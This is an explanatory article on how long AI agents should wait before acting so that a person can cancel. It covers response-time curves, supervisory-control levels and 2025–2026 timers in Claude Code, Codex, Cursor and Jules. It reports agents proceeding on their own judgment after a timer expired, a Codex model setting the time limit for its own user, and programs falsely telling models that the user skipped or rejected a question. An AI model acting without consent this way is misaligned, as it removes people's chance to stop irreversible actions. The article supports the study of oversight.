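# How long to delay an AI agent's action so that a person can cancel it

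## What a delay before an agent's action has to leave time for

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to send messages, edit files, run commands or move money. Some agents announce an action, wait a set time, and then take it unless a person cancels. Several coding agents gained timers of this kind in 2025 and 2026. The waiting period is called the *cancellation window*. A short window may close before anyone has read the announcement, but a long one delays every action, even though only an occasional one is wrong.

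### The stages of a response

For example, a shop's marketing agent drafts an email to 2,000 customers. The manager asked for 20 percent off garden furniture, but the draft offers 20 percent off everything. At 2 p.m. the agent puts a notice on the manager's computer and phone, with a cancel button and a 60-second countdown.

The notice first has to arrive. The agent's countdown is already running while the notification travels through other companies' servers, and the notification may then sit for a while on a phone set to silent. If it appears eight seconds into a 60-second delay, the manager has 52 seconds left and no way of knowing that. Then she has to notice it, which depends on whether she is looking at that screen or talking to a supplier. Finally, she has to unlock the phone, sign in and find the right tab before she can cancel the action.

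Next she has to read the email and understand what is wrong with it. Understanding is the harder step here, because the draft is fluent, the links work, and she can see the mistake only if she remembers the instruction or looks it up. Before she decides to cancel, she may also wonder whether a colleague changed the offer. Even after she presses cancel, the email may go out. The cancellation has to reach the mail service before the first message leaves, and an agent that checks for cancellations only between steps will finish the step it is on.

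Her *response time* is the time from the announcement to the moment the cancellation takes effect. The stages add up because each one mostly has to wait for the one before. For example, she cannot start reading the notice while her phone is in another room. A designer can shorten some stages, for instance by putting the terms of the offer at the top of the notification and the cancel button inside it. A person can also skip some. If the agent can easily announce the email again later, it makes sense to cancel first and read afterwards, so that reading, understanding and deciding don't have to fit within the delay.

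Anyone who measures response times has to check which stages the measurement covers. A test in which people click as soon as a box appears measures little more than the time they take to notice the box and respond. A delay of that length would leave a person no time to find a mistake in the agent's action.

### The response curve and its tail

Response times vary from one occasion to the next. Each stage, such as reading a paragraph, takes some minimum time but has no maximum. A phone call, a lunch break or a forgotten password can stretch a half-minute response to half an hour. Most response times therefore cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. Engineers often model them with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

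Suppose, as an invented example, that the manager tries to cancel 20 mistaken emails over a year. Twelve of her responses take 30 seconds, four take 90 seconds, two take four minutes and two take fifteen minutes. The two slowest responses raise the mean to 150 seconds, but a window of that length lets her stop only 16 of the 20 emails. She needs a window of four minutes to stop 18, and fifteen minutes to stop all 20.

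The mean response time is misleading because a cancellation that arrives even slightly late is useless. On the twelve quick occasions she has two minutes to spare, but she can't use that time on the day when she is on the phone. A designer needs to know the share of responses that have arrived by the time the window closes. The *response curve*, $F(w)$, gives that share for a window of length $w$. In the example, $F$ is 0.6 at 30 seconds, 0.8 at 90 seconds, 0.9 at four minutes and 1 at fifteen minutes.

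The curve also gives percentiles. The 95th percentile of response time is the time by which 95 of 100 responses have come, so a designer who sets the window there accepts that 5 in 100 cancellations will arrive too late. The right percentile depends on the harm a mistake does compared with the harm of waiting. In the manager's case, stopping the last two mistaken emails would delay every email the agent sends by eleven more minutes, and nearly all of those emails are correct.

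Some announcements never get a response. If the manager misses one in ten for good, the curve flattens out at 0.9, so there is no 95th percentile and no window is long enough to cover 95% of announcements. An average over the responses that did arrive leaves out the missed announcements. The mean times of the stages add up to the mean time of the whole response, but summing the eight 95th percentiles will usually give too long a window, because a person is seldom at her slowest in every stage on the same occasion. Timing whole responses from end to end avoids this problem.

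### Presence, and the chance of seeing the mistake

The manager's twelve quick responses and her two slow ones probably come from different situations. When the cancellation window opens, the person may be watching the agent, working on something else, or away. Here, *presence* means which of these states the person is in. Each state has its own response curve, and combining the curves hides the effect of presence, which matters most.

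People who oversee machines understandably drift out of the first state. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had by the early 1980s created many jobs with heavy responsibility but little to do, in which supervisors made important contributions rarely and at unpredictable times. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in *Automation*, a chapter of its design standard for equipment, that people cannot stay aware of a system passively and that reducing their active involvement may slow their responses in an emergency. People tend to become less involved in overseeing an agent that has worked well for weeks.

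Software rarely has information about whether the person is busy or free. Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, reviewed 90 systems in which people and programs analyse data together through interactive charts. Of the 207 agents they classified, including the human users, only two signalled to others whether they were busy or free. This does less harm in those systems, whose users are normally at the screen, than it would with an agent that sends email at night.

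Put together, presence, the response curves and the person's judgement give the chance that a mistake gets cancelled:

$$P(\text{cancelled in time}) = r \times \sum_{s} p_s \, F_s(w)$$

Here $s$ runs over the states of presence, $p_s$ is the share of time the person spends in state $s$, $F_s(w)$ is the response curve for that state, and $r$ is the chance that a person who looks at the announcement recognises the mistake. The sum is the chance that the person responds in time. Multiplying by $r$ excludes the cases where the person looked in time but missed the mistake.

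The relation limits what waiting can achieve. Suppose the manager is away with her phone off for 30 percent of the announcements, and recognises 8 mistakes in 10 when she looks. A window shorter than her absences cannot stop more than 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of the mistakes, even if she reacts instantly whenever she is there. A window that outlasts every absence raises the limit to 80 percent. After that, only an announcement that makes the wrong discount easier to see can raise it further.

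The formula simplifies in two places. It uses the share of time spent in each state, which is right only if the agent announces its actions at random moments. An agent that finishes its long jobs at three in the morning will make far more of its announcements while the manager is away than the share of time implies. In that case, the formula should use the share of announcements made in each state. It also treats $r$ as fixed, although a person with ten seconds left may recognise less than one with ten minutes, and someone in the middle of other work may skim. If there is evidence of this, $r$ should go inside the sum, with a separate value for each state. A real calculation also needs measured curves, and getting them is most of the difficulty.

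### When the window closes without a reply

So far, the system has sent the email if the person didn't reply. The *expiry rule* determines whether, when the window closes without a reply, the system proceeds with the action, keeps waiting, or drops the action.

| Expiry rule | Mistaken email, nobody replies | Correct email, nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 2,000 customers receive it | It goes out on schedule |
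| Keep waiting | It stays unsent | It stays unsent until somebody replies |
| Drop the action | It never goes out | It never goes out, and somebody has to ask for it again |

The length of the window is decisive for safety only under the first rule. Under the other two, the action doesn't happen unless the user responds, so the arrangement is an *approval gate*, with or without a deadline. A window and a gate can look identical on the screen, down to the countdown, so a user who is used to gates may mistake a window for one and assume that the email won't be sent until she approves it.

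When the agent's action is a mistake, a gate makes it irrelevant whether the manager is present or how quickly she responds. The email goes out only if she approves it without seeing what is wrong with it, so stopping it depends only on $r$. But a gate can also hold up correct actions. If the sale ends at midnight and the manager is on a plane, the sale is lost. If the agent asks for approval forty times a day, she may stop reading what she approves, and $r$ falls.

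Under any of the rules, the facts behind an action can change while the agent waits. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even a brief delay between looking at a screen and clicking on it can cause a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which the agent acts on a state of affairs that has since changed. A cancellation window deliberately lengthens that delay. During a one-hour wait, some of the 2,000 customers may unsubscribe, or the garden furniture may sell out. The agent therefore has to check its facts again when the window closes. If the check changes the action, the person has in effect approved something else, so the agent should announce the new action and restart the wait.

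### Supervisory control

The idea of giving a person limited time to stop a machine comes from research on *supervisory control*, in which a machine acts on its own for short periods while a person monitors it and steps in now and then. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share the work of searching the sea floor and recovering objects. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. At level 6 of its most widely cited version, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto" before it acts.

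At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, which is the approval gate. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the human. Level 6, which provides the window, doesn't specify a duration, but the duration determines which of these two levels it resembles. If the window is too short for anyone to use, level 6 amounts to level 7, even with a cancel button.

An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, applies the scale to air traffic control and places the decision aids then reaching controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, below the level at which the computer would act unless vetoed. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, noted that Sheridan and Parasuraman had compared human and automatic decisions by accuracy alone, and pointed to a 1999 analysis in which Inagaki added time-critical conditions, such as the moments after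 an engine fails during take-off. The relation above depends on both accuracy, through $r$, and speed, through $F(w)$. The designer has the advantage of choosing how long to delay the email, whereas speed and runway length fix how long a pilot has after an engine failure.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects to using a single scale. He separates the level of automation from the level of human control and argues that a system can be high on both. Cancellation windows support his argument. Two agents that do identical work can both be at level 6 even if one has a five-second window and the other a full day, but only the second leaves an absent manager any control.

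### Research on agents and the timing of pauses

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, which is how much software a team produces per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time. Deliberate pacing means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people get real opportunities to oversee it. For example, an agent might pause before it carries out an important decision, or hold back later work until a review is complete.

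They mainly argue that reviewing an action afterwards is often a poor substitute for pausing before it. In their example, an agent chooses a software library and then builds components and tests on top of it without asking. By the time a developer looks, undoing the choice means redoing everything that depends on it. An email to 2,000 customers is worse, because it can't be unsent. They also warn against stopping too early, before there is enough information to judge. The shop's window should therefore open only after the agent has written the draft. If the agent announces "I will email customers about the sale" before then, the manager can't see that the discount is wrong.

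They observe that developers who wrote code by hand thought about it while writing. An agent writes code quickly, but the developer still needs as long to think about it, so someone has to add a delay to leave time for that.

The evidence behind the proposal is thin, and Reichel and colleagues present it as a vision with a research agenda. They draw on 20 sources, 12 of them outside the academic literature, which they found largely by searching for writing on slow software and related "slow" movements. Most of those sources assume that people write the code themselves. The second of their three open research questions is how the timing of an intervention affects oversight. They plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review after the fact, looking at whether developers spot and understand the agent's decisions and how much effort, time and rework the oversight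 takes.

Stähle and colleagues classify the systems they reviewed by how the agent handles delay: it acts at once, waits a fixed time, waits for a time that it calculates from some metric, or waits until another agent, who may be the user, acknowledges the action. The last is an approval gate. The second and third could each serve as a cancellation window if the system announces the action and lets the user stop it, but the classification doesn't record whether the systems do this or how long the agents wait. Neither group timed a person trying to stop an agent, so the available response curves have to come from older settings in which people respond to a machine under time pressure, such as driving, control rooms and on-call work.

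## Question and approval timers in coding agents, 2025 and 2026

Coding agents write, run and change software for a developer. When there are several ways to do a task, they can stop to ask a question or request approval for a plan. The makers of several agents have limited how long the agent waits for a reply. Users' complaints about these limits show what goes wrong when an agent treats silence as an answer.

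### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its question tool, AskUserQuestion, shows the developer one to four multiple-choice questions. Until July 2026, the agent waited indefinitely for the answers.

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, in which the agent waited only 60 seconds for a user to answer a question. The fullest account is nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion article that summarises a long analysis of the program's code by Olaf Alders, a developer. After 60 seconds, the tool told the model that nobody had responded and that the user might be away from the keyboard, and instructed it to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds, and until then the question looked the same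 as one with no time limit. If a user answered part of a multi-part question and then left, the timer submitted the completed answers and the model guessed the rest.

Anthropic left the change out of the release notes for versions 2.1.198 and 2.1.199. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported it on GitHub. Within an hour another user pointed to an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. The thread received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

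In the release note for Claude Code 2.1.200, Anthropic said that question dialogs would no longer continue by themselves by default and that users could opt in to an idle timeout. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates the release to 03:51 UTC on 3 July, the day after Nogin's report. Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026) that the new setting accepts "never", the default, or a time such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Claude Code reads this setting only from a user's personal settings, so a team cannot impose a timer on its members through a shared project file.

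The optional timer also ends differently from the original one. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), when time runs out the program submits whichever option the user has selected, or no selection, regardless of which option is marked "Recommended". If the first option is highlighted when the user leaves, it becomes the answer.

Some users discovered the timer while they were at the computer. On 9 July a developer described in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) how the agent had answered its own question three times in one session. The developer was probably running an earlier version, since 2.1.200 waits by default. They recalled thinking for "a few seconds" before the agent first did this, but if the timer worked as Alders found, at least a minute had passed. People lose track of time while they are thinking, so asking users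 how long they need is a poor way to set a timer.

### Using silence to detect absence

Thariq, the engineer on the Claude Code team who built the question tool and made the change, explained it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He said he added the timer after a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside Anthropic was good. He apologised for the rollout and said the timer should have been opt-in and mentioned in the release notes. He also said he hadn't really intended the question tool as a safety gate when he built it, but realised some users had come to treat it as one.

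The problem he described is real. Another commenter recalled leaving the agent on a job that should have run for hours, then coming back to find that it had asked a question early on and stopped. The timer was meant for users who are away, and it counted anyone who didn't respond as away. But a developer may also be silent for a minute while reading the question, checking a file or weighing two designs.

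The shorter the timer, the more often it expires while the developer is still thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks 100 questions. The developer is away for 20 of them and at the screen for the other 80, and 12 of those 80 answers take more than a minute. A 60-second timer then expires 32 times, 12 of them while the developer is present. If only one of the 80 answers takes more than five minutes, a five-minute timer expires 21 times, only once while the developer is present. The longer timer adds four minutes of waiting to each of the 20 absences, which matters little in a job that runs for hours. So 60 seconds looks short even for the purpose Thariq gave.

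A developer who runs several agents at once is more likely to miss a timer. Boris Cherny, who also works on Claude Code, has advocated working this way, according to nocode.tech. If five agents each ask a question at the same moment and the developer needs 25 seconds to answer each one, only the first two answers arrive within the minute. The other three agents decide for themselves, even though the developer was answering questions the whole time. A response curve measured on one agent at a time would not show this problem.

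Users can also tell the agent whether they are present. One commenter in the Hacker News thread reported good results from telling the model that he was going to make dinner and that it should work alone for the next two hours, or, at other times, that it should bring him results before making structural changes. This takes the developer one sentence and gives the agent information that would otherwise be inferred from the timer. It works only when people know in advance that they are about to leave and the model follows the instruction.

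### Codex, Cursor and Jules

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a question tool much like Claude Code's. *Codex App Server*, OpenAI's documentation for software that connects to Codex, describes it as an experimental way to ask the user one to three short questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes the tool's timer. The account is second-hand, and Todd Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents and so has an interest in the subject. A question can include an optional field, autoResolutionMs, that sets how many milliseconds must pass before the program displaying the question may resolve it without the user. When a timer is running, users see a 60-second countdown, after which Codex selects an answer and continues.

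In Codex the model can fill in this field when it asks a question, and so set the time limit for the person who is supposed to direct it. Mercer's first remedy is a standing instruction telling the model to leave the field out. Some users found that this worked, but others still saw the countdown, so the second remedy is a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. On 31 July 2026 users were still waiting for OpenAI to add an off switch. A commenter in Thariq's thread said that OpenAI had refused, and that some customers had modified the open-source parts of Codex to get one.

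Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had two kinds of time limit. The first applies when the agent asks to switch modes, for example into plan mode, in which it proposes a plan before it changes any code. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user described asking for plan mode, turning to other work, and returning to find that the agent had treated the switch as rejected. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that these approvals expire after 15 seconds. If one expires while the user is in another program, Cursor reports to the agent that the user rejected the switch. System notifications can alert the user, but they don't extend the time. The reply suggested selecting plan mode by hand before submitting the request, or turning on automatic approval for every mode change.

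Cursor's second limit applied to questions, and its causes are harder to determine. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, users reported that questionnaires of up to ten questions disappeared before they had finished, and that their written answers were lost. Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff confirmed that users couldn't adjust or disable the timeout and defended it as the best default for most people.

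In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Baillie (2026) had the agent ask eight sets of questions over about 15 hours and left them unanswered. All eight expired, after delays of 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes. An earlier set, left overnight, had expired after about 44 seconds. The same kind of question could expire after 18 minutes in one run and 2 hours 20 minutes in the next, so its length and format did not explain the difference. At least one question expired while Baillie was typing an answer.

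A reply apparently from Cursor staff blamed these delays on a bug. When an idle connection dropped, the program lost track of the open question, resolved it with an empty answer, and sent the model the standard message for a skipped question. That fits Baillie's irregular delays, but a deliberate timer may have existed too. A reply in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread about a June 2026 version, said that Cursor had removed automatic skipping on a timeout. The user who had complained then ran three tests, and the agent moved on in all three, including one with an answer half typed and another with an option selected but not confirmed. The reply to those results asked whether the skip came after about six minutes, which may have been the length of the old timer. A later reply to Baillie said that from version 3.10 the agent keeps the question open and waits, even if the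 connection drops.

Jules, Google's coding agent, works on a copy of the developer's project in a virtual machine and presents a plan before it writes any code. According to Google's help page *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself on a timer, "so there is no need to babysit." The page gives no duration. Because the timer is meant for users who have left, it avoids Claude Code's mistake of cutting off somebody who is still reading. But users who have left can't see the plan, so the wait mainly helps those who switch briefly to another tab and come back in time to object.

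| Agent and prompt | Duration | What starts the clock | Notice to the user | Expiry rule | What the model is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198, question | 60 seconds | No response to the question | Countdown in the last 20 seconds | Proceed | Nobody responded; use best judgment |
| Claude Code from 2.1.200, question | No limit by default; 60 seconds, 5 or 10 minutes if chosen | An idle dialog | User turns the timer on | Keep waiting by default; otherwise proceed | The option selected at the time, or no selection |
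| Codex, question | 60 seconds in the case Mercer describes | The question, if it carries a time limit | Countdown | Proceed with a selected answer | Mercer does not say |
| Cursor, mode switch | 15 seconds | The request for approval | Optional system notification | Drop the switch | The user rejected it |
| Cursor before 3.10, question | 44 seconds to over 3 hours in Baillie's tests | A dropped connection, perhaps also a timer | None; the panel stayed open | Proceed | The user skipped the questions |
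| Cursor from 3.10, question | No limit | Not applicable | Question stays open | Keep waiting | Nothing until the user replies |
| Jules, plan | Google gives no figure | The user navigating away | Mentioned in the help page | Proceed | Google does not say |

### What the model learns when time runs out

A language model's only information about its user comes from the text it receives. When a developer goes to lunch, nothing changes in the conversation until the program adds a message, which the model cannot independently check. Two timers of the same length can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on the message the program adds when they expire.

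Suppose an agent is reorganising a customer database and asks whether to delete an old column of phone numbers, but the developer is at lunch and never sees the question. If the program reports only that nobody has replied, the agent can leave the column alone and work on something else. If the program also tells the agent to use its best judgment, as Claude Code 2.1.198 did, the agent may delete the column. Even then, the agent has been told that nobody replied, so it can mention in its final summary that it made the decision itself.

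Cursor's message read "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have." An agent that receives this has reason to believe that the developer saw the question and didn't mind which way it went. It has little reason to ask again, and a cautious agent may go ahead when it would have stopped if it had known the user was absent. If a program instead returns the highlighted option, and that option was "delete", the agent receives what looks like an instruction, and it may rely on that instruction later when it finds a second column of phone numbers.

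A false refusal causes a different kind of harm. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, when a person denies an action, Claude reads the accompanying message and may adjust its approach. This is useful when the person objected, but if a timer issued the denial, the agent may look for another way to do the task because of an objection nobody made.

Cursor drops a mode switch when its timer expires. Dropping an action is normally the cautious choice, but a switch into plan mode would have made the agent show its plan before editing the code. The user who had asked for more oversight got less because they looked away for 15 seconds. Whether dropping an action is safe depends on what the agent is asking to do.

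Baillie and other Cursor users asked for a separate timeout message, so that the agent could tell whether a user was away or had chosen to skip the question. Cursor instead removed the case in which a question could be skipped without the user doing anything, and the apparent staff reply said that the team had not added a separate message. This is enough if the fix keeps working, but if anything else closes a question automatically, the model will again receive it as the user's choice. In the meantime, Baillie had written a rule telling the agent to note the time before and after each question, ignore any skip message from its own program, ask again in plain text and end its turn.

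False reports also make logs less reliable for setting timers. In Cursor's logs, a timeout and a deliberate skip would carry the same text. A designer using those logs to learn how long developers take to answer would count unanswered questions as decisions. The designer would then overestimate how many people responded and could misjudge where the response curve flattens out.

Some mistaken answers are unrelated to timers. Several commenters in the Hacker News thread complained that clicking on the terminal window just to bring it to the front had selected an answer. The model also receives this kind of click as a choice. Anthropic has removed another source of false answers in its cloud service, Cowork. Scripts that run after a question there can no longer replace the user's answer, and Claude reads the original, according to Anthropic's change notes.

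Expired questions can also mislead the user. In the Cursor threads, the panel stayed on the screen after the agent had moved on, and answers submitted then did nothing or left the session stuck. Similarly, if a cancel button still looked active after an email had gone out, a person who pressed it would believe they had stopped the message.

### Questions and dangerous actions

For riskier actions, Claude Code and Codex both offered an approval prompt that keeps waiting, regardless of any timer on their questions. Claude Code's question timer didn't apply to plan approvals or to permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a command or change a file. Anthropic's developer guide states that a permission request can stay open indefinitely, with the agent paused until somebody responds. If the program can't keep running that long, it can save the session, exit and resume later. Codex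 also handles approvals for commands, file edits and network requests separately from its questions.

But the boundary depends on how the developer has set up the agent. Many teams switch off permission prompts or approve certain commands in advance, because constant interruptions defeat the purpose of automation. As a result, the question tool, which Thariq had built for clarifying instructions, became a safety gate for some of its users. For example, if a team has approved its deployment command and the agent asks whether to deploy to the test system or the live one, no permission prompt will follow. The question is then a person's last chance to prevent a mistake, and a 60-second timer lets the agent proceed without an answer.

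A user can cancel an action by pressing one button, and can sometimes leave the thinking until afterwards, but to answer a question they have to understand the options and choose one, sometimes after investigating. Cursor's users complained that its questionnaires needed this kind of work. Answering should usually take longer than cancelling, even when the stakes are the same, so 60 seconds could be long enough for a cancel button even though it was too short for some questions.

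A cancellation window normally precedes an action that the agent thinks is right, and most such actions probably are. An agent asks a question when it sees more than one reasonable path and is unsure which the user wants, so its guess is more likely to be wrong than its ordinary actions are. Proceeding without a reply is therefore harder to justify after a question than after a cancellation window, unless all the options are acceptable or the agent can easily undo its choice.

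Jules is nearer to the safe end because its code is in a virtual machine and the developer can still reject it. A poor plan wastes the time spent carrying it out and reviewing the result, although Reichel and colleagues' warning about work built on an unreviewed decision applies here too.

Mercer recommends that the rule for expired timers depend on the action's consequences. For read-only research, the agent may choose the narrowest option if the user is unavailable. Before writing data, sending messages outside the company, buying things, changing permissions or deleting anything, it should stop and wait for the user. This lets overnight jobs continue without treating silence as consent to an irreversible step. The weakness is that the agent has to classify its own actions, and a command that looks like a harmless edit can affect things outside the project.

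### Reasons for the numbers

None of the vendors appears to have published a reason for the length of its timer. Thariq explained why Claude Code needed a timer, but not why it should run for 60 seconds. The reply defending Cursor's question timeout said it suited most users but gave no response times to support that. Google's help page explains why a user might want Jules to continue alone, but not how long Jules waits first.

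The timers' lengths also don't depend on how much the user has to do. Claude Code's timer allowed one minute for either one question or four, so four questions left 15 seconds each to read the options and decide. Codex's three questions would get 20 seconds each. Cursor gave the user 15 seconds to approve a change of mode, which may be plenty for a developer looking at the request but is useless to one who has switched to another program. A timer based on response times would at least account for the number of questions and the length of the text, and would allow more time when the user's attention is elsewhere.

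The companies could collect the missing data, because their programs display the questions and receive the answers. They could record how long each answer takes and whether the window was in front at the time. A version that waits indefinitely would also capture the slow answers. The data would show how response times to questions differ depending on whether the window is in front. It would not show how quickly people notice and cancel a harmful action, because answering an agent that has asked for help is a different task. To measure that, a company would have to announce actions that it knows to be wrong and time the people who try to stop them.

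## Gmail's Undo Send and the reactions of a person at the screen

After a user clicks Send, Gmail waits a few seconds before sending the message and shows an Undo link while it waits. It did this long before coding agents had timers, and some designers now recommend the same delay for agents. According to *Time-Delayed Execution*, a page in the anonymous interface-design catalogue AI Design Patterns, the delay "maps directly" onto agents that send emails, commit code or charge payments. Whether a delay this short suits agents depends on why it works for email and how quickly a person at a screen can respond.

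### How Undo Send works

Gmail holds the message in a queue, as ABC News' *Google Adds Gmail Feature Undo Send* explained in 2009. Clicking Undo removes the message from the queue and reopens it as a draft. If the user does nothing, Gmail sends the message when the delay expires, even if the browser crashes during the wait, as the feature's designer explained at its launch (Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*). After that, there is no other way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

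Gmail users can choose to have 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel a sent message, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The default is five seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*).

An article in Vice traces the idea for Undo Send to 2006, when Michael Leggett, then working on Google Finance, tried to click "Save Now" and accidentally sent an unfinished email to a Google executive. After he moved to Gmail, he found that an engineer, Yuzo Fujishima, was working on something similar. Fujishima wanted a special outbox that would hold each email for five minutes. In March 2009, Google released a version that held each email for five seconds, as an optional experiment.

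Leggett's "theory" was that people needed five seconds to catch most regrettable emails. InternetNews' *Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* reported that testing had shown this, but his post mentions no test, only that the feature had saved him several times. The Minnesota Daily reported that users soon asked for more time. The Next Web's *Gmail's "Undo Send" will now let you "undo" up to 30 seconds* (2010) reported that Google raised the maximum to 20 seconds in July 2010 and to 30 a month later, and called five seconds clearly too short.

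In 2015 Google made Undo Send a regular setting, still off by default, for people with "second thoughts immediately after sending" (Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015)). Google doesn't appear to have explained the delay lengths it offers, or to have published how many regretted emails each one catches. The evidence that a delay of seconds is enough consists of users' stories about emails they stopped.

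In 2015, Gmail's Undo link disappeared as soon as the user left the page, whatever delay they had chosen, according to Miami University's *Oops! Didn't mean to send that* (2015). Someone who had chosen 30 seconds but opened another message after three seconds had only those three seconds to cancel.

### The fastest possible response

Nobody can cancel an action faster than they can see a signal and move a finger. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*) timed this in 1,469 adults in New Zealand. A black-and-white bull's-eye flashed every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and each person pressed a mouse button as soon as it appeared, 120 times in about four minutes. The mean *simple reaction time*, the time to make one fixed response to an expected signal, was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting screen and mouse delays.

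The standard deviation was 27 milliseconds between people and 40 milliseconds between one person's own presses. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, those figures imply a 95th percentile of about 320 milliseconds. People also failed to respond within a second to about 3 percent of the flashes, even though they were watching the screen with a finger on the button and had nothing else to do. Counting those misses, it took about 340 milliseconds for 95 percent of the flashes to get a response.

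Cancelling also involves a choice, at least between stopping the email and letting it go. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers, who pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. They took 550 milliseconds on average, 319 more than in the simple task. Within one person, response times had a standard deviation of 162 milliseconds, and the same lognormal estimate puts the 95th percentile at about 880. The volunteers took roughly 50 milliseconds longer to reject letters that shared the blue P's colour or shape than to reject the orange F, which shared neither. They pressed the wrong button about 6 percent of the time.

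*Hick's law* describes how reaction time grows with the number of choices:

$$T = a + b\,H, \qquad H = \log_2 n$$

Here $T$ is the mean reaction time, $n$ is the number of equally likely choices, $H$ is the uncertainty in bits, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from data. The psychologist W. E. Hick published the work behind this formula in 1952. He connected ten lamps to ten Morse keys, one for each finger, and had the apparatus light a lamp at random every five seconds. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review of the law's use in interface design, reports that each bit of uncertainty added about 200 milliseconds to the reaction time in this task.

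Doubling the number of equally likely choices adds one bit to $H$. For example, a notice with four equally likely buttons (send now, edit, postpone and cancel) has an $H$ of 2, so the law predicts that choosing takes 400 milliseconds longer than with a single button.

Liu and colleagues argue that Hick's law seldom matters for interfaces. Practice reduces the reaction time added per bit, which fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds after two months in one experiment they cite. The added time also nearly disappears when the response matches the signal naturally, as when people read a digit aloud. They advise designers to study instead how people search the screen and make decisions. For a cancellation window, this suggests that removing a button from the notice saves a few tenths of a second at most, whereas a user who can't find the cancel button may lose several seconds.

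People in both New Zealand tests already had a finger on the button, but someone cancelling an email has to move the mouse to a small link at the edge of the screen and click it. A reasonable allowance for that is a second to a second and a half, or longer if the person's hands are on the keyboard. Adding this to the slow end of choice reaction time gives about two to two and a half seconds, which is roughly the least a designer can allow for a person who is looking at the right part of the screen and can tell at a glance whether to cancel. A five-second window gives that person about three more seconds to think.

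### Reading before deciding

In the laboratory tasks, people had to understand nothing longer than a letter. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and older people and those reading English as a second language read more slowly. The average is well below the 300 words a minute that researchers and programmers often assume.

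At 238 words a minute, a person takes about 30 seconds to read a 120-word email once, which is as long as Gmail's longest Undo Send window. The table gives the time at other speeds. Its rates for scanning and skimming are estimates by the reading researcher Carver. Brysbaert, who discusses Carver, finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

| How the person reads | Words per minute | Time for 120 words |
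|---|---|---|
| Scanning for a particular word | 650 | 11 seconds |
| Skimming for the main ideas | 450 | 16 seconds |
| Reading, fast end of the usual range | 300 | 24 seconds |
| Reading, average | 238 | 30 seconds |
| Reading, slow end of the usual range | 175 | 41 seconds |
| Finding a word that doesn't fit, harder text | 130 | 55 seconds |

The last row comes from a kind of test closer to an agent supervisor's job. In several old reading tests, students read short paragraphs and marked the word near the end of each one that didn't fit the meaning. They read about 309 words a minute on easy text. On the harder Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. These rates include the time to mark the word. But unlike a person checking an agent's email, the students knew that every paragraph contained a mistake and roughly where it was.

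The shop manager with the mistaken discount email had 52 seconds left on her countdown when the notice reached her. If the email is 120 words long, an average reader who starts at once needs 30 seconds to read it, which leaves 22 seconds for everything else, while a slow reader has 11 seconds left. In the 15 seconds that Cursor allowed for a mode switch, an average reader reads about 60 words.

Reading time is only a lower bound on understanding, because the manager still has to compare the offer with what she asked for.

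### Why seconds are enough for the sender

A delay of a few seconds is enough for Undo Send because the sender wrote the message and already knows what it contains and what she meant. Leggett gives the examples of a forgotten attachment and an email to the wrong Larry. The sender can notice slips like these without an announcement.

A Gmail user starts the countdown herself by clicking Send, so she is already at the screen, often with a hand on the mouse, and doesn't need a phone notification. If she notices a mistake at once, two or three seconds are enough to click Undo.

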